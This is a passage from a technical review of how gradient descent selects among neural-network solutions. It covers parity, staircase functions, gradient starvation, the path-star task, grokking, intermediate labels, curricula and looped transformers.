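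They could reproduce the results of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss, but not with an architecture they had built to have no preference for simple functions. The volume of parameter space a solution occupies therefore matters, and it depends heavily on the architecture. But Peleg and Hein's results show that SGD also selects among the solutions that fit, so volume alone does not predict which solution training reaches.

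### Two algorithms for one function

Sensitivity can explain why a heuristic beats an exact solution. On eight bits, a rule that outputs "even" only when there are exactly four ones has an average sensitivity of 4.4, compared with 8 for parity. Extending the rule to output "even" for two and six ones as well makes it almost exact, but raises its average sensitivity to 7.9. A bias towards low sensitivity therefore favours the cruder rule, as long as the training data allow it.

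The running bit and the exact count compute the same function, so they have the same average sensitivity and sensitivity profile. Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on sharpness depends only on the network's output and size, so it is also the same for both within one architecture. These results give no reason to expect one solution rather than the other.

One of them could still occupy a larger volume of parameter space. The sampling studies don't test this, because they score networks by their accuracy on new data, and two exact solutions have the same accuracy. To compare the volumes, researchers would have to sample networks that compute the function and then inspect each one to see which algorithm it uses. This may be feasible with four bits, because there are only 16 strings to get right. However, a random function would compute parity one time in 65,536, and a random network will probably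 do so less often.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a theory of these volumes. It considers a large ReLU network of width W and depth D with random weights, keeping only settings that fit n examples. If a small network of width w and depth d can compute the target, the large network is wrong on at most about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because many settings of the large network embed the small one, and together they outweigh the settings that fit the examples but fail elsewhere.

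The factor d seems to favour parallel solutions. A small error in one layer can grow in the next, so a deep small network generally tolerates less variation in its weights, and the proof guarantees it less volume. But Madhow and Wang show that this penalty nearly disappears for deep networks that stay stable when their weights change slightly. A running bit that each layer resets to exactly 0 or 1 might be stable in this way. The proof also gives only a minimum for the volume around each small network, so even if the guaranteed minimum is larger for the count, the count may not occupy more volume.

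## The order of learning: how an early heuristic can block a later algorithm

The share of parameter space that computes a function does not depend on the path training takes. But gradient descent passes through many intermediate networks, and an exact solution lowers the loss less for a network that already has a good heuristic than for one that has learned nothing.

### Simple functions first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for at each point in training. A linear classifier adds up its inputs with fixed weights and answers according to whether the total is positive. If F is the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the correct label, their measure is

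μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

The first term is the information the network's answers give about the labels. The second is the information they add for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answers. When μ equals the first term, the linear classifier accounts for everything the network gets right.

In one test, a network had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from the last five. By the time the network performed as well as the linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of its success, while a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels accounted for only 31%. This comparison slightly favours the linear classifier, because for this task Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best matched the network. As training went on, μ levelled off instead of falling, even after the network had fitted every training image,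 so the network kept what the linear rule got right and added to it. In a further test, they compared an 18-layer network with small networks of two, four and six layers instead of a linear classifier, and found a similar but less clear-cut sequence.

Nakkiran and colleagues left open why this happens. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, show that gradient descent can produce an order by itself. In their simplest model, each coefficient σ is the Nth power of a weight, as if N layers each multiplied the input by the same number. It approaches its target σ* at the rate

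dσ/dt = σ^(2−2/N)(σ* − σ).

Suppose two coefficients both start at 0.01, and their targets are 12 and 3. With N = 1, both are halfway to their targets at time 0.69. With N = 2, the first is halfway at time 0.59 and the second at 1.90, because a small coefficient grows slowly and a larger target speeds up its growth. Running the model takes one multiplication per coefficient in either case, so the amount of computation cannot explain the order.

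Small transformers also go through stages. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained them to choose which of several equally long branches of a graph leads to a goal. The networks had eight layers, all of which ran at every stage. They typically first learned to name any one of the branches, which is no better than guessing. Then they either learned to search the graph and reached perfect accuracy, or memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones.

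### Staircases and leaps

An early partial solution can make the rest easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of bits written as +1 and −1:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and g = x₁x₂x₃.

Both functions depend on the same three bits out of d, and the learner has to find which three. The first term of f correlates with a single bit, so gradient descent can find x₁ quickly. Multiplying f by x₁ then gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, because the square of any bit is 1. A network that can already use x₁ can therefore find x₂ as easily as it found x₁. Multiplying f by x₁x₂ gives x₂ + 1 + x₃, where the third bit also appears on its own. In g, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the label. The researchers prove that a network with one hidden layer, in a standard idealisation of very wide networks, can learn f from a number of examples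 proportional to d, but cannot learn g from that many.

Functions like f are called *staircases*. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the idea to functions with missing steps. The *leap* of a function is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps to learn, or about d steps if L is 1. They prove a version of this for some functions of normally distributed inputs, using a modified training procedure. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

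| Function | Leap | Training steps for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

In an experiment with 100 bits, the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the four terms one at a time, with long plateaus between them.

Even a lone product gives training a small bias in the gradient to start from, as the hidden progress on sparse parity showed, but training can use that bias only slowly.

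In a staircase function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the early terms are parts of the final answer. Learning x₁ leaves an error of x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which contains all the remaining terms. By contrast, a heuristic that imitates the exact solution on most examples reduces the error that the exact solution would have removed.

### How early success weakens the signal

Classifiers and language models usually train with the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The gradient with respect to the right answer's score has size 1 − p, so an example changes the weights a lot when the network gets it wrong and hardly at all when p is close to 1.

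Suppose a network starts at p = 0.5 on every example and then learns a heuristic that raises p to 0.99 on 90% of them. The average signal per example falls from 0.5 to

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

About 85% of the remaining training signal comes from examples that the heuristic doesn't cover. This signal may lead to an exact solution, depending on what else would fit those examples. If there are few of them, memorising them may be easier. The signal is stronger, at 0.108, if the heuristic is confidently wrong on them, with p = 0.01. Some optimisers, such as Adam, adjust each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient, which partly compensates for a general weakening of the signal but does not change the balance between examples.

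If the first solution is right on every training example, as it is when both solutions are exact, the signal falls to 0.01. Once a network counts the ones in a bit string correctly, it gets almost no signal for learning the running bit, and vice versa.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases in which frequent features leave too little gradient for rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates a related effect with two classes of points on a plane. A network with 500 hidden units normally learned a curved boundary between the classes. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimiser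 did not restore the curved boundary.

The paper also proves that strengthening one feature can reduce a network's final response to another. The theorem assumes two classes, two slightly coupled features and a network so wide that its features stay fixed during training. Under those assumptions and with weight decay, the loss has a single lowest point, so training ends there whichever feature the network learns first. The theorem therefore describes competition between features, in which one can suppress the other without being learned earlier.

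Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large output scores restored the curved boundary. The network was the same and took as much computation to run as before, so a preference for less computation does not explain the change.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which easy labels might use up the signal for a hard one. A *path-star* graph has a central node with several arms of equal length. The network reads the edges in shuffled order, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path to the goal. For example, if the edges are 7→3, 5→2, 3→6, 8→1, 5→7 and 2→8, with 5 at the centre and 6 as the goal, the answer is 5, 7, 3, 6. Only the choice between 2 and 7 is difficult, and tracing back from 6 to 3 to 7 settles it.

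Language models normally train by *teacher forcing*, in which the network sees the correct earlier symbols when it predicts the next one. Given the path so far, 5 and 7, it can find 3 by looking up the edge that starts at 7, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The cheat fits every label except the first choice, so the network has to learn the whole backward search from that label alone. If each of four steps has ten candidate operations, and one wrong operation makes the answer useless, there are 10,000 combinations to try and no signal from partly correct ones.

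The researchers trained two transformers, one pretrained, and Mamba, a recurrent design, on 200,000 graphs. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as if they had chosen an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, as they would if they were using the cheat. Networks that had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, learned the task far better, so gradient descent can find the backward steps when each has its own label. When the researchers hid the correct earlier symbols, the networks could no longer use the cheat and solved some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs they failed to fit even the training data.

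Later work suggests that the cheat is only part of the problem. Xu and colleagues removed it by training only on the first choice. Their small transformer learned the task with arms of three nodes but failed with four, and adding layers, width or attention heads did not help. A network can therefore fail even without easy labels in its training data, at the same arm length where Bachmann and Nagarajan reported chance accuracy on the first choice.

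*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Supervision is "adulterated" when the input reveals so much that the labels teach a different task. With the standard set-up, Frydenlund's eight-layer transformers failed on graphs of only nine nodes after training on up to 100 million fresh examples. Several changes made small graphs learnable while keeping teacher forcing. In one, the question named a random node on the correct arm instead of always naming its end. This left the cheat available, but some questions now needed only one or two backward steps. Frydenlund argues that success depends on including smaller versions of the search in training, not on blocking the cheat. None of the methods scaled well to larger graphs, and it is still not known why the original task is so hard.

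Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that one extra label per position can be enough for a network to learn the task. On graphs with two arms, networks that predicted only the next symbol stayed at 50% accuracy, while networks that also predicted the symbol after it reached 100%. On binary trees, where every step involves a choice and the cheat does not work, ordinary training began to succeed, but the extra labels still helped in most settings. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% on path-star graphs with a different change to the objective, training the network to predict its own next internal state.

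### When training replaces an early solution

A later solution can also replace an early one. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data quickly, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using invented facts about 2,000 entities. An eight-layer transformer learned 40,000 single facts, like "Barack's wife is Michelle", and many facts that follow from two single ones, like the year Barack's wife was born.

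After about 14,000 steps, the network was over 99% accurate on the training facts but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect on new combinations too. To see what had changed inside the network, Wang and colleagues swapped internal states between inputs and checked whether the answer was different. In the final network, the lower layers looked up the intermediate entity (Michelle) and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. The link from the intermediate entity to the answer was very weak at first and grew during the delay. They infer that the network had probably been memorising most combined facts as single entries at first.

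This change from one look-up to two in sequence is the opposite of what a preference for low serial depth predicts. Wang and colleagues explain it by how much each method has to store. With 7.2 combined facts for every single fact available for combining, memorising means storing about 314,000 facts, while the two-step method stores at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. Weight decay favours the method that needs less storage, even after the training loss provides little signal. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made the change come sooner. With 18 combined facts per single fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so the early solution hardly delayed the later one.

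The replacement was incomplete. Even after two million steps, the network failed with single facts that had never appeared in a combination during training, because its upper layers had never stored them.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether a new method replaces the old one. In transformers that share weights between layers, they found that the two-step path formed early in training for facts that often appeared in combinations. Long training then connected the remaining facts to that path. When the training data included enough combinations of those remaining facts, the network used the same path for them without the long delay. With a different set of extra examples, accuracy on new combinations still rose late, but the intermediate entity did not appear in the middle layers. A late rise in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network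 has switched to a step-by-step solution. They limit their conclusions to weight-shared networks, whereas Wang and colleagues' main experiments used separate weights in each layer.

Networks trained on chains of variables also gave up an early shortcut, counting minus signs, which answered only one of the 12 questions. On path-star graphs, by contrast, Bachmann and Nagarajan saw no grokking, even though they allowed for it by training the models that required less compute for up to 500 passes through the data.

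### Low-hanging fruit

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a 2023 AI safety research programme, turns these order effects into a general account of training. Gradient descent makes the easiest improvement available at each point, so it tends to build a collection of small circuits that each lower the loss independently. A single, more elegant algorithm may need fewer parameters in total but not lower the loss until most of them are right.

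As a rough example, suppose each parameter has two possible values and the learner has to guess. Finding 10 correct values and then another 10 takes up to about 2,000 guesses if each group earns its own reward. Finding 15 that work only together takes up to about 33,000, although a solution with 15 values is simpler than one with 20. Gradient descent is not blind guessing, so the real gap is smaller, but a simpler solution can still be harder to learn.

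The post tests the idea on images that combine a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which reveals the label. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. This is compatible with gradient starvation, although it looks like the opposite. If each feature determines the label for 90% of images and the network guesses among ten labels on the rest, one feature alone gives a loss of 0.23. If their failures are independent, both together give 0.023. Learning the second feature therefore still cuts the loss tenfold, and neither feature was much easier to learn than the other. Starvation is most likely when one feature is much stronger and nearly sufficient.

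The post compares its view with speed priors that penalise depth, since both favour parallel programs. Its reason, however, is that parallel pieces are easy to learn, because each can reduce the loss before the others exist. According to the post, training should also find a sequence of steps if each step reduces the loss as it is learned, and repeating this could produce a highly sequential algorithm. A speed preference gives no reason to expect that. The post's view does not fully fit one observation from a network trained on modular addition, where circuits often formed in pairs or triples, while a purely greedy search should find them one by one.

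### Order effects and the four explanations

The best test of the four explanations comes from the larger models in Xu and colleagues' experiments. When fine-tuned on searches of a single length, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did clearly better than chance on searches of up to five steps, but stayed at chance on six, seven or eight. Yet models fine-tuned on five steps could then solve problems of up to eight steps without further training. The models therefore had enough layers for eight steps, and some setting of their weights could carry them out. Those weights take no longer to run than the ones that fail. A weak training signal explains the failure, while too few layers or a speed preference does not.

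Volume is harder to rule out. Training might miss the weights that carry out the longer search simply because they are very rare. But volume alone doesn't explain why a network that first learned five steps can reach weights that also work for eight, while training on eight steps from the original weights cannot, because that difference depends on the path training takes. Volume is a more plausible explanation of grokking, since long training with weight decay might slowly move a network from a solution that is easy to reach to one that occupies more of weight space.

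Most of this evidence concerns a heuristic or a memorised table competing with an algorithm. When two exact solutions compete, the leap can't distinguish them because it is a property of the function. The parity of eight bits has a leap of eight whether a network counts or keeps a running bit. But the two solutions can score differently while partly learned, and in the eight-bit example only the count then does better than chance. If the network learns to count first for that reason, cross-entropy then leaves almost no signal for learning the running bit. This would explain why some networks count without appealing to a preference for speed, but it assumes that the network starts out weighting the bits about equally.

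## Experiments that add intermediate labels or easier examples

If a weak training signal keeps gradient descent from finding an algorithm, a stronger signal should let it find the algorithm without any change to the network. Researchers strengthen the signal with either intermediate labels or easier examples that need fewer steps. Suppose a network fails when it trains on the final answers to hard examples, but an identical network succeeds with this help. Suitable weights then exist, so gradient descent must have failed to find them for the first network.

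A speed preference does not explain such a failure, because a preference between two solutions cannot make training miss both. This inference is weaker for the many experiments in which the network also writes out its steps and reads them back, because that gives it more serial computation as well as more labels.

### Networks that fail on their own training data

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on various small problems. One was the parity of eight bits, with a label only for the final answer. After training on 65,536 examples, five networks were right on 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of those examples.

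A network can do badly on new data because it cannot express the function, because training found weights that fit only the training examples, or because training found no weights that fit at all. Low accuracy on the training examples rules out overfitting. It is also implausible that the network cannot express the function, since there are only 256 eight-bit strings, the network has about three million weights, and one layer is enough to count. Altabaa and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to optimisation. However, each run lasted only 2,048 steps, so longer training might have succeeded.

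The result is evidence against the idea that counting is easy to find. Four layers are too few for the running bit, so the solution that training missed was a parallel one. Even a crude rule that only checks for exactly four ones scores 77%, and none of the five networks came close to that score.

In another task, the network starts at the last symbol of a string, finds that symbol's previous occurrence, and hops to the symbol just after it. In the string c a b c d b, one hop leads from the final b to the second c, and another leads from there to a. The networks learned one hop even on strings of 256 symbols. They learned two hops only on strings of eight symbols and never learned three, although transformers can express both.

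Extra labels helped networks learn to determine whether a graph contains a particular edge. The input lists the graph's edges and then names the edge in question. The networks failed when only the final yes-or-no answer was labeled. When each listed edge was also labeled for whether it was the one in question, they learned the task at every size from 8 to 256 nodes except 128, where the best run narrowly missed the 90% threshold.

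These labels required no extra passes through the network. But Altabaa and colleagues also moved the question to the front of the input, so the network could immediately compare each edge with the question. They don't report a run with only that change, so the labels may explain only part of the improvement. The task is also a single look-up, so there is no chain of steps to learn.

### Labels for a tree of two-bit parities

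Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied the parity of a hidden subset containing half of the input bits. They arranged the hidden bits in a tree, in which each node is the parity of two bits or of two earlier nodes. With 32 input bits, 16 in the subset, the tree has 14 intermediate nodes and the answer at the top. During training, the network reads the input and the correct values of all earlier nodes, then predicts the next node. At test time, it reads its own predictions instead of the correct values.

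The labels replace one huge search with several small ones. Without them, training has to find the right 16 bits among about 601 million possible subsets. Each labeled node is the parity of two of the 46 or fewer symbols before it, so there are at most 1,035 pairs to choose from at each node. The variance bound for parities limits the part of the gradient that depends on the target to about 0.004% of the gradient's overall scale without the labels, and to a few percent with them.

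Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network with these labels learns the parity in a polynomial number of updates, while full gradient descent on final answers needs exponentially many. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, which learned the 32-bit problem easily with the labels but had learned nothing after more than two million steps without them. Their theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time, because one can label the output of every gate in a circuit for that function. Labels this detailed therefore help with shallow circuits as well as deep ones.

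However, the network with labels also outputs 14 intermediate bits before it answers, while the network without labels outputs none, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra computation.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) makes a fairer comparison. It uses the same kind of tree and a one-layer transformer that repeatedly processes its own output to fill in the nodes. Earlier proofs showed that training on final answers alone is hard, and the paper extends them to large but finite training sets. With teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough to learn parity, using slightly more than d² examples for d input bits, ignoring constants.

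One update is enough because attention starts out equal over all earlier positions. The gradient for each node then includes a term for every pair of earlier bits, which is the product of those two bits and the node's label, averaged over the examples. This product is always 1 for the correct pair, because the label is the product of the two bits. For other pairs it is usually 1 about as often as −1, so the average is close to zero. A single large step therefore moves attention to the correct pair at every node.

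Without teacher forcing, errors at the bottom of the tree carry through to every level above. Kim and Suzuki proved that training can still succeed, learning one level per update, if a filter blanks out each level until the one below it has been learned. This version still needs a label for every node.

The experiments used 64-bit strings with 32 bits in the subset. The network with teacher forcing and the one with the filter both learned the parity. A network that had the labels but neither aid improved on some of the nodes, but its final answers stayed at chance. A control network applied the same layer 31 times, as the teacher-forced network does at test time, but was trained only on the final answer. It learned nothing, so extra serial computation is not enough by itself.

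This control does not compare a step-by-step solution with a parallel one. Kim and Suzuki fixed the network's feedforward function, which can turn the sum of two bits into their parity but can't do this for more bits, so the network could not solve the task by counting ones. The tree is also closer to a parallel solution than to a running bit. It has 31 nodes, but its longest chain has only five, because nodes on the same level don't depend on one another. The labels helped the network learn a parallel algorithm, which it then wrote out one node at a time.

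### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a general measure of when final answers give too little signal to learn from. The *globality degree* of a task is the smallest number of input symbols that, together with counts of how often each symbol occurs in the input, carry usable information about the answer. They conjecture that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if this number stays constant as the input grows.

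The parity of a hidden subset of k bits has globality k, as long as the subset contains no more than half of the input bits. The parity of all the bits has almost no globality, because the number of ones determines the answer. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some ordinary transformer can learn the full parity by averaging the bits in its first layer and memorising the answer for each average. The near-chance scores on eight bits are evidence against this, at least for short training.

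The main example is the *cycle task*. A graph has 2n nodes, which form either one ring or two rings of n, and the network has to tell whether two given nodes are connected. Any n−1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. The number of training steps rose roughly exponentially with n for networks of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, and the smallest failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7. Yet a parallel solution needs little depth, because each round can double the distance over which connections are known, so three rounds cover paths of eight edges.

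Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random weights cannot efficiently learn to beat chance on a variant with one ring or three. They extended the proof to networks that generate intermediate symbols and read them back before answering, when only the answer is labeled. These networks have additional serial computation and still fail, like the control in Kim and Suzuki's experiment.

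Transformers learned parity easily when Abbe and colleagues also gave them labels for the intermediate symbols they write. The labels were the running product of the relevant bits, which is the running-bit method written out, so each one depends on only two earlier symbols. Labels for a parallel tree and labels for a sequential chain both work, so the number of symbols each label depends on seems to matter more than whether the algorithm is parallel.

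For the cycle task, the labels traced the path from one node to the next, and transformers learned this easily too. But a network can produce a correct chain of steps without learning a rule it can keep applying on longer paths. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on 24-node graphs with six-step paths. It quickly reached perfect accuracy on those but failed on graphs of the same size with 12-step paths.

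An *inductive scratchpad* fixed this by hiding all the written states except the latest and renumbering the positions, so that every step looks like the first. The network then handled 12 steps. On parity, the same method extended networks trained on up to 30 bits to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random seed. The labels made the chain learnable, but the network applied one rule throughout only when it was restricted in what it could read.

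### Learning to search from traces

The path in the cycle task never branches. For graphs with branches, one can use *depth-first search*, which moves from the current node to an unvisited neighbour and returns to the previous node when none is left. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient training can teach this procedure to a two-layer transformer from written traces of the search.

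In their network, one attention head gives a high score to every unvisited neighbour and cancels the scores of visited ones. A second head gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the network backtracks only when no unvisited neighbour remains. The proof follows the attention weights under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and shows that the scores grow in the right order. All the training traces come from one small graph with its nodes renamed at random, yet the network's error falls towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. In a numerical test with 16 nodes, the learned rule eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs.

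The network has less to learn here than the title suggests, because Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and the matrices that determine what each head copies, and trained only the matrices that determine where the second layer attends. The starting weights also had a special form that already slightly favoured the right matches. They did not train a network without traces for comparison, and the result would be hard to interpret anyway, because two layers leave little room for a long search in a single pass. The proof shows that a sequential procedure can be easy to learn when every move has a label, whereas on the path-star task the network has to learn a whole backward search from one label.

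### Easier examples instead of labels

Easier examples can strengthen the training signal without any written steps. *Curriculum learning* means training on easy examples first, then harder ones. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) describes a proof that a two-layer network learns parities with less time and data if it starts on strings with few 1s.

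Strings with few ones help because they reveal which bits matter. Suppose the label is the parity of ten hidden bits, with zeros and ones coded as +1 and −1. If ones and zeros are equally common, no single bit correlates with the label. If each bit is a one only 10% of the time, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label is 0.8⁹ × 0.36, or about 0.05, while for an irrelevant bit it remains zero. Gradient descent can use this difference to find the ten bits and then continue on ordinary strings.

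Abbe and colleagues also tried adding easier examples to the cycle task, with no scratchpad. When training mixed sizes from n = 2 to n = 7, the network learned the sizes in order of difficulty and began to beat chance on n = 7 within 30,000 steps. The same kind of network trained only on n = 7 had learned nothing after 100,000 steps. In another version, training moved on to larger sizes without repeating the smaller ones, and the network forgot the smaller ones. That suggests it had not learned a general procedure for following edges, though they did not look inside the network.

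*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a curriculum can work in a deeper network. The task starts with one of N objects and applies 2k rearrangements in turn. Half of the rearrangements appear in the input, and the network has to learn the other half, which are hidden. With five objects and k = 8, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible combinations of hidden rearrangements. If a statistical query learner sees only full-length problems, the number of queries or examples it needs grows exponentially with k.

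Gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples if training starts with k = 1 and doubles the length at each stage. Short problems let the network learn the hidden rearrangements separately, and each later layer joins two stretches that the previous layer has already computed. Mixing all the lengths from the start also works. Wang and colleagues note that networks in earlier experiments also had difficulty learning the hopping task unless training included examples with fewer hops. The networks of Altabaa and colleagues may have lacked such examples.

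The network in this proof has log₂ k + 1 layers, or four for k = 8, which is too few to apply the rearrangements one by one. With the curriculum, it learns a parallel solution that gradient descent could not efficiently find from hard examples alone. An algorithm can therefore be hard for gradient descent to find even if it is parallel rather than step-by-step.

### Which comparisons isolate the search for weights

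Writing out a chain of steps also changes the function the network has to compute for each symbol, and on Hahn and Rofin's account this makes the solution less fragile. Success with a written chain might therefore reflect a larger volume of suitable weights as well as a better training signal. Adding labels inside a single pass, or using a curriculum that ends on the original examples, does not change the final function.

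| Study | Is the computation the same with and without the help? | Solutions the network had room for |
|---|---|---|
| Wies and colleagues, parity | No, the labels come with written steps | Not clear for the transformer |
| Kim and Suzuki, parity | Yes, 31 passes in both cases | Tree only |
| Abbe and colleagues, written search | Not in the experiments, but their proof covers written steps without labels | Step-by-step search, once written out |
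| Ma and Sojoudi, search | No comparison | Step-by-step search, once written out |
| Altabaa and colleagues, edges | Yes, but the question also moved | A single look-up |
| Abbe and colleagues, easier cycles | Yes | At least a parallel one |
| Wang and colleagues, rearrangements | Yes | Parallel only |

The two curriculum studies of single-pass transformers, on cycles and on rearrangements, come closest to meeting the standard. Wang and colleagues' staged version meets it most fully because its last stage contains no easy examples. The same weight settings therefore fit the final data with or without the curriculum, so their volume alone cannot explain why training reaches them only with the curriculum. When easy examples stay in the training data, as in the first cycle experiment, they also change which weights fit that data, which makes volume harder to rule out.

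None of these studies gives a network enough layers to work step by step in a single pass, adds intermediate labels or easier examples, and then checks which of two exact solutions it learned. Intermediate labels within a single pass don't guarantee a step-by-step solution, since Liu and colleagues' shallow networks fit their labels with parallel solutions.

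## Experiments that change the architecture or the starting weights

A looped transformer that runs one shared layer eight times uses as much compute as an ordinary transformer with eight separate layers of the same width, and has the same serial depth. If the two learn different solutions to the same problem, compute or serial depth can't be the reason.

The loop doesn't make new solutions possible either. Copying the shared weights into eight separate layers gives an ordinary network that computes the same function, so an ordinary network can express everything the loop can. What sharing does is remove some solutions and change how training moves. In an ordinary network, each layer's copy of a weight gets its own gradient. In a looped network, the single copy gets the sum,

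dL/dw = dL/dw₁ + dL/dw₂ + … + dL/dw₈,

where L is the loss and w₁ to w₈ are the weight as each pass uses it. Anything training learns from one pass therefore changes all the others.

Looped networks can still use parallel solutions. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a one-layer network that follows a chain of p hops in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 passes, so eight hops take five passes.

### Six steps in eight layers

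The experiment with triangle symmetries applies this test to a problem where both kinds of solution fit in the networks, which had eight layers for a problem of at most six steps. A triangle has six symmetries: three rotations (including the one that leaves it unchanged) and three reflections. A step-by-step solution therefore needs a table of only 36 entries, while a table of whole sequences needs 46,656.

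Looped networks usually learned the step-by-step solution when the loss covered only the answer, but not when it covered every symbol. Ordinary networks trained with the answer-only loss fitted part of that solution into their last three layers, in only some runs. They did better when the training data favoured long problems, with 36 of length six for every one of length one, but were still unreliable. Looped networks didn't need this weighting.

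The experimenter then looked inside two ordinary networks, both trained with the weighting. Network A had trained on the answer alone until it was always right, and then on every symbol. Network B had trained on every symbol throughout. The experimenter applied the output layer to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what the network would answer if it stopped there. In network A, the six successive states became readable in layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. In network B, the intermediate states never rose above chance, and the final answer began to appear in layer 3, which is too early for the network to have taken six steps.

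Erasing internal states confirmed the difference. A step-by-step solution needs each state only up to a certain layer. Erasing the states after that layer left both networks almost 100% accurate, while erasing them at that layer ruined the accuracy of network A but not network B. Network A therefore passes states along, although it seems to merge some steps, since two pairs of states appear in the same layer. Network B may not have memorised the full table. Combining six symmetries in pairs also takes three rounds, and these tests don't rule out that it used several small tables.

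One person did this work and published no success rates, and the results vary with the random seed. It is still evidence against a speed preference, because sharing weights made the step-by-step solution more common.

### Random symbols and true states

Intermediate labels usually help training, but the extra targets in the triangle experiment were of a different kind and got in the way. With a loss on every symbol, the network is trained to predict the next symmetry in the problem, which is random. The best it can do is give each of the six symmetries a probability of 1/6, for an average loss of 1.79. It makes these predictions at the same positions where the step-by-step solution stores its intermediate states.

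Suppose the stored state leaks into the output, so that the network gives that state a probability of 0.5 and the other five 0.1 each. The average loss rises from 1.79 to 2.03, and training removes the leak, perhaps before the state has become useful for the final answer. If the target were the true state, the same leak would cut the loss from 1.79 to 0.69, and training would strengthen it. When the loss is computed on the answer alone, the leak doesn't affect it. The experimenter likewise suspects that this leaves the network free to write intermediate values, but did not test the idea.

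Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models*, measured how much it helps to train networks on correct intermediate states. The task was to add up numbers and give the remainder after division by m, which is parity when m = 2. On parity strings of up to 20 bits, a six-layer transformer trained only on final answers never learned the task. When the label at every position was the correct running remainder, it learned the task from about 2,000 examples.

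### One update rule or many

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the transformer with two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a dense state-space model, which multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current input. They searched for the smallest training set that let at least one of 15 runs become nearly perfect on unseen examples. The search took over 190,000 training runs. The table gives the results for remainders after division by 5, on sequences of 2 to 10 numbers.

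| Labels | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Not learned | 707 | 285 |
| Running remainder at each number | 14,500 | 107 | 17 |
| Running remainders written out after the input | 1,100 | 28,400 | 19,500 |

When trained on sequences of up to 20 numbers with a label at each number, the transformer needed two million examples and the LSTM needed 80. Having too few layers could explain much of that gap, since the transformer's six layers can't carry out 19 additions in sequence. That explanation is weaker for sequences of up to five numbers, which need at most four additions. The transformer still needed 2,600 examples on these shorter sequences, compared with 387 for the LSTM, when both were trained on final answers only.

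The researchers also tested whether networks reuse one rule across lengths. They trained separate networks on each length from 2 to L, added up the examples these needed, and divided by the number that one network needed to learn all the lengths together:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

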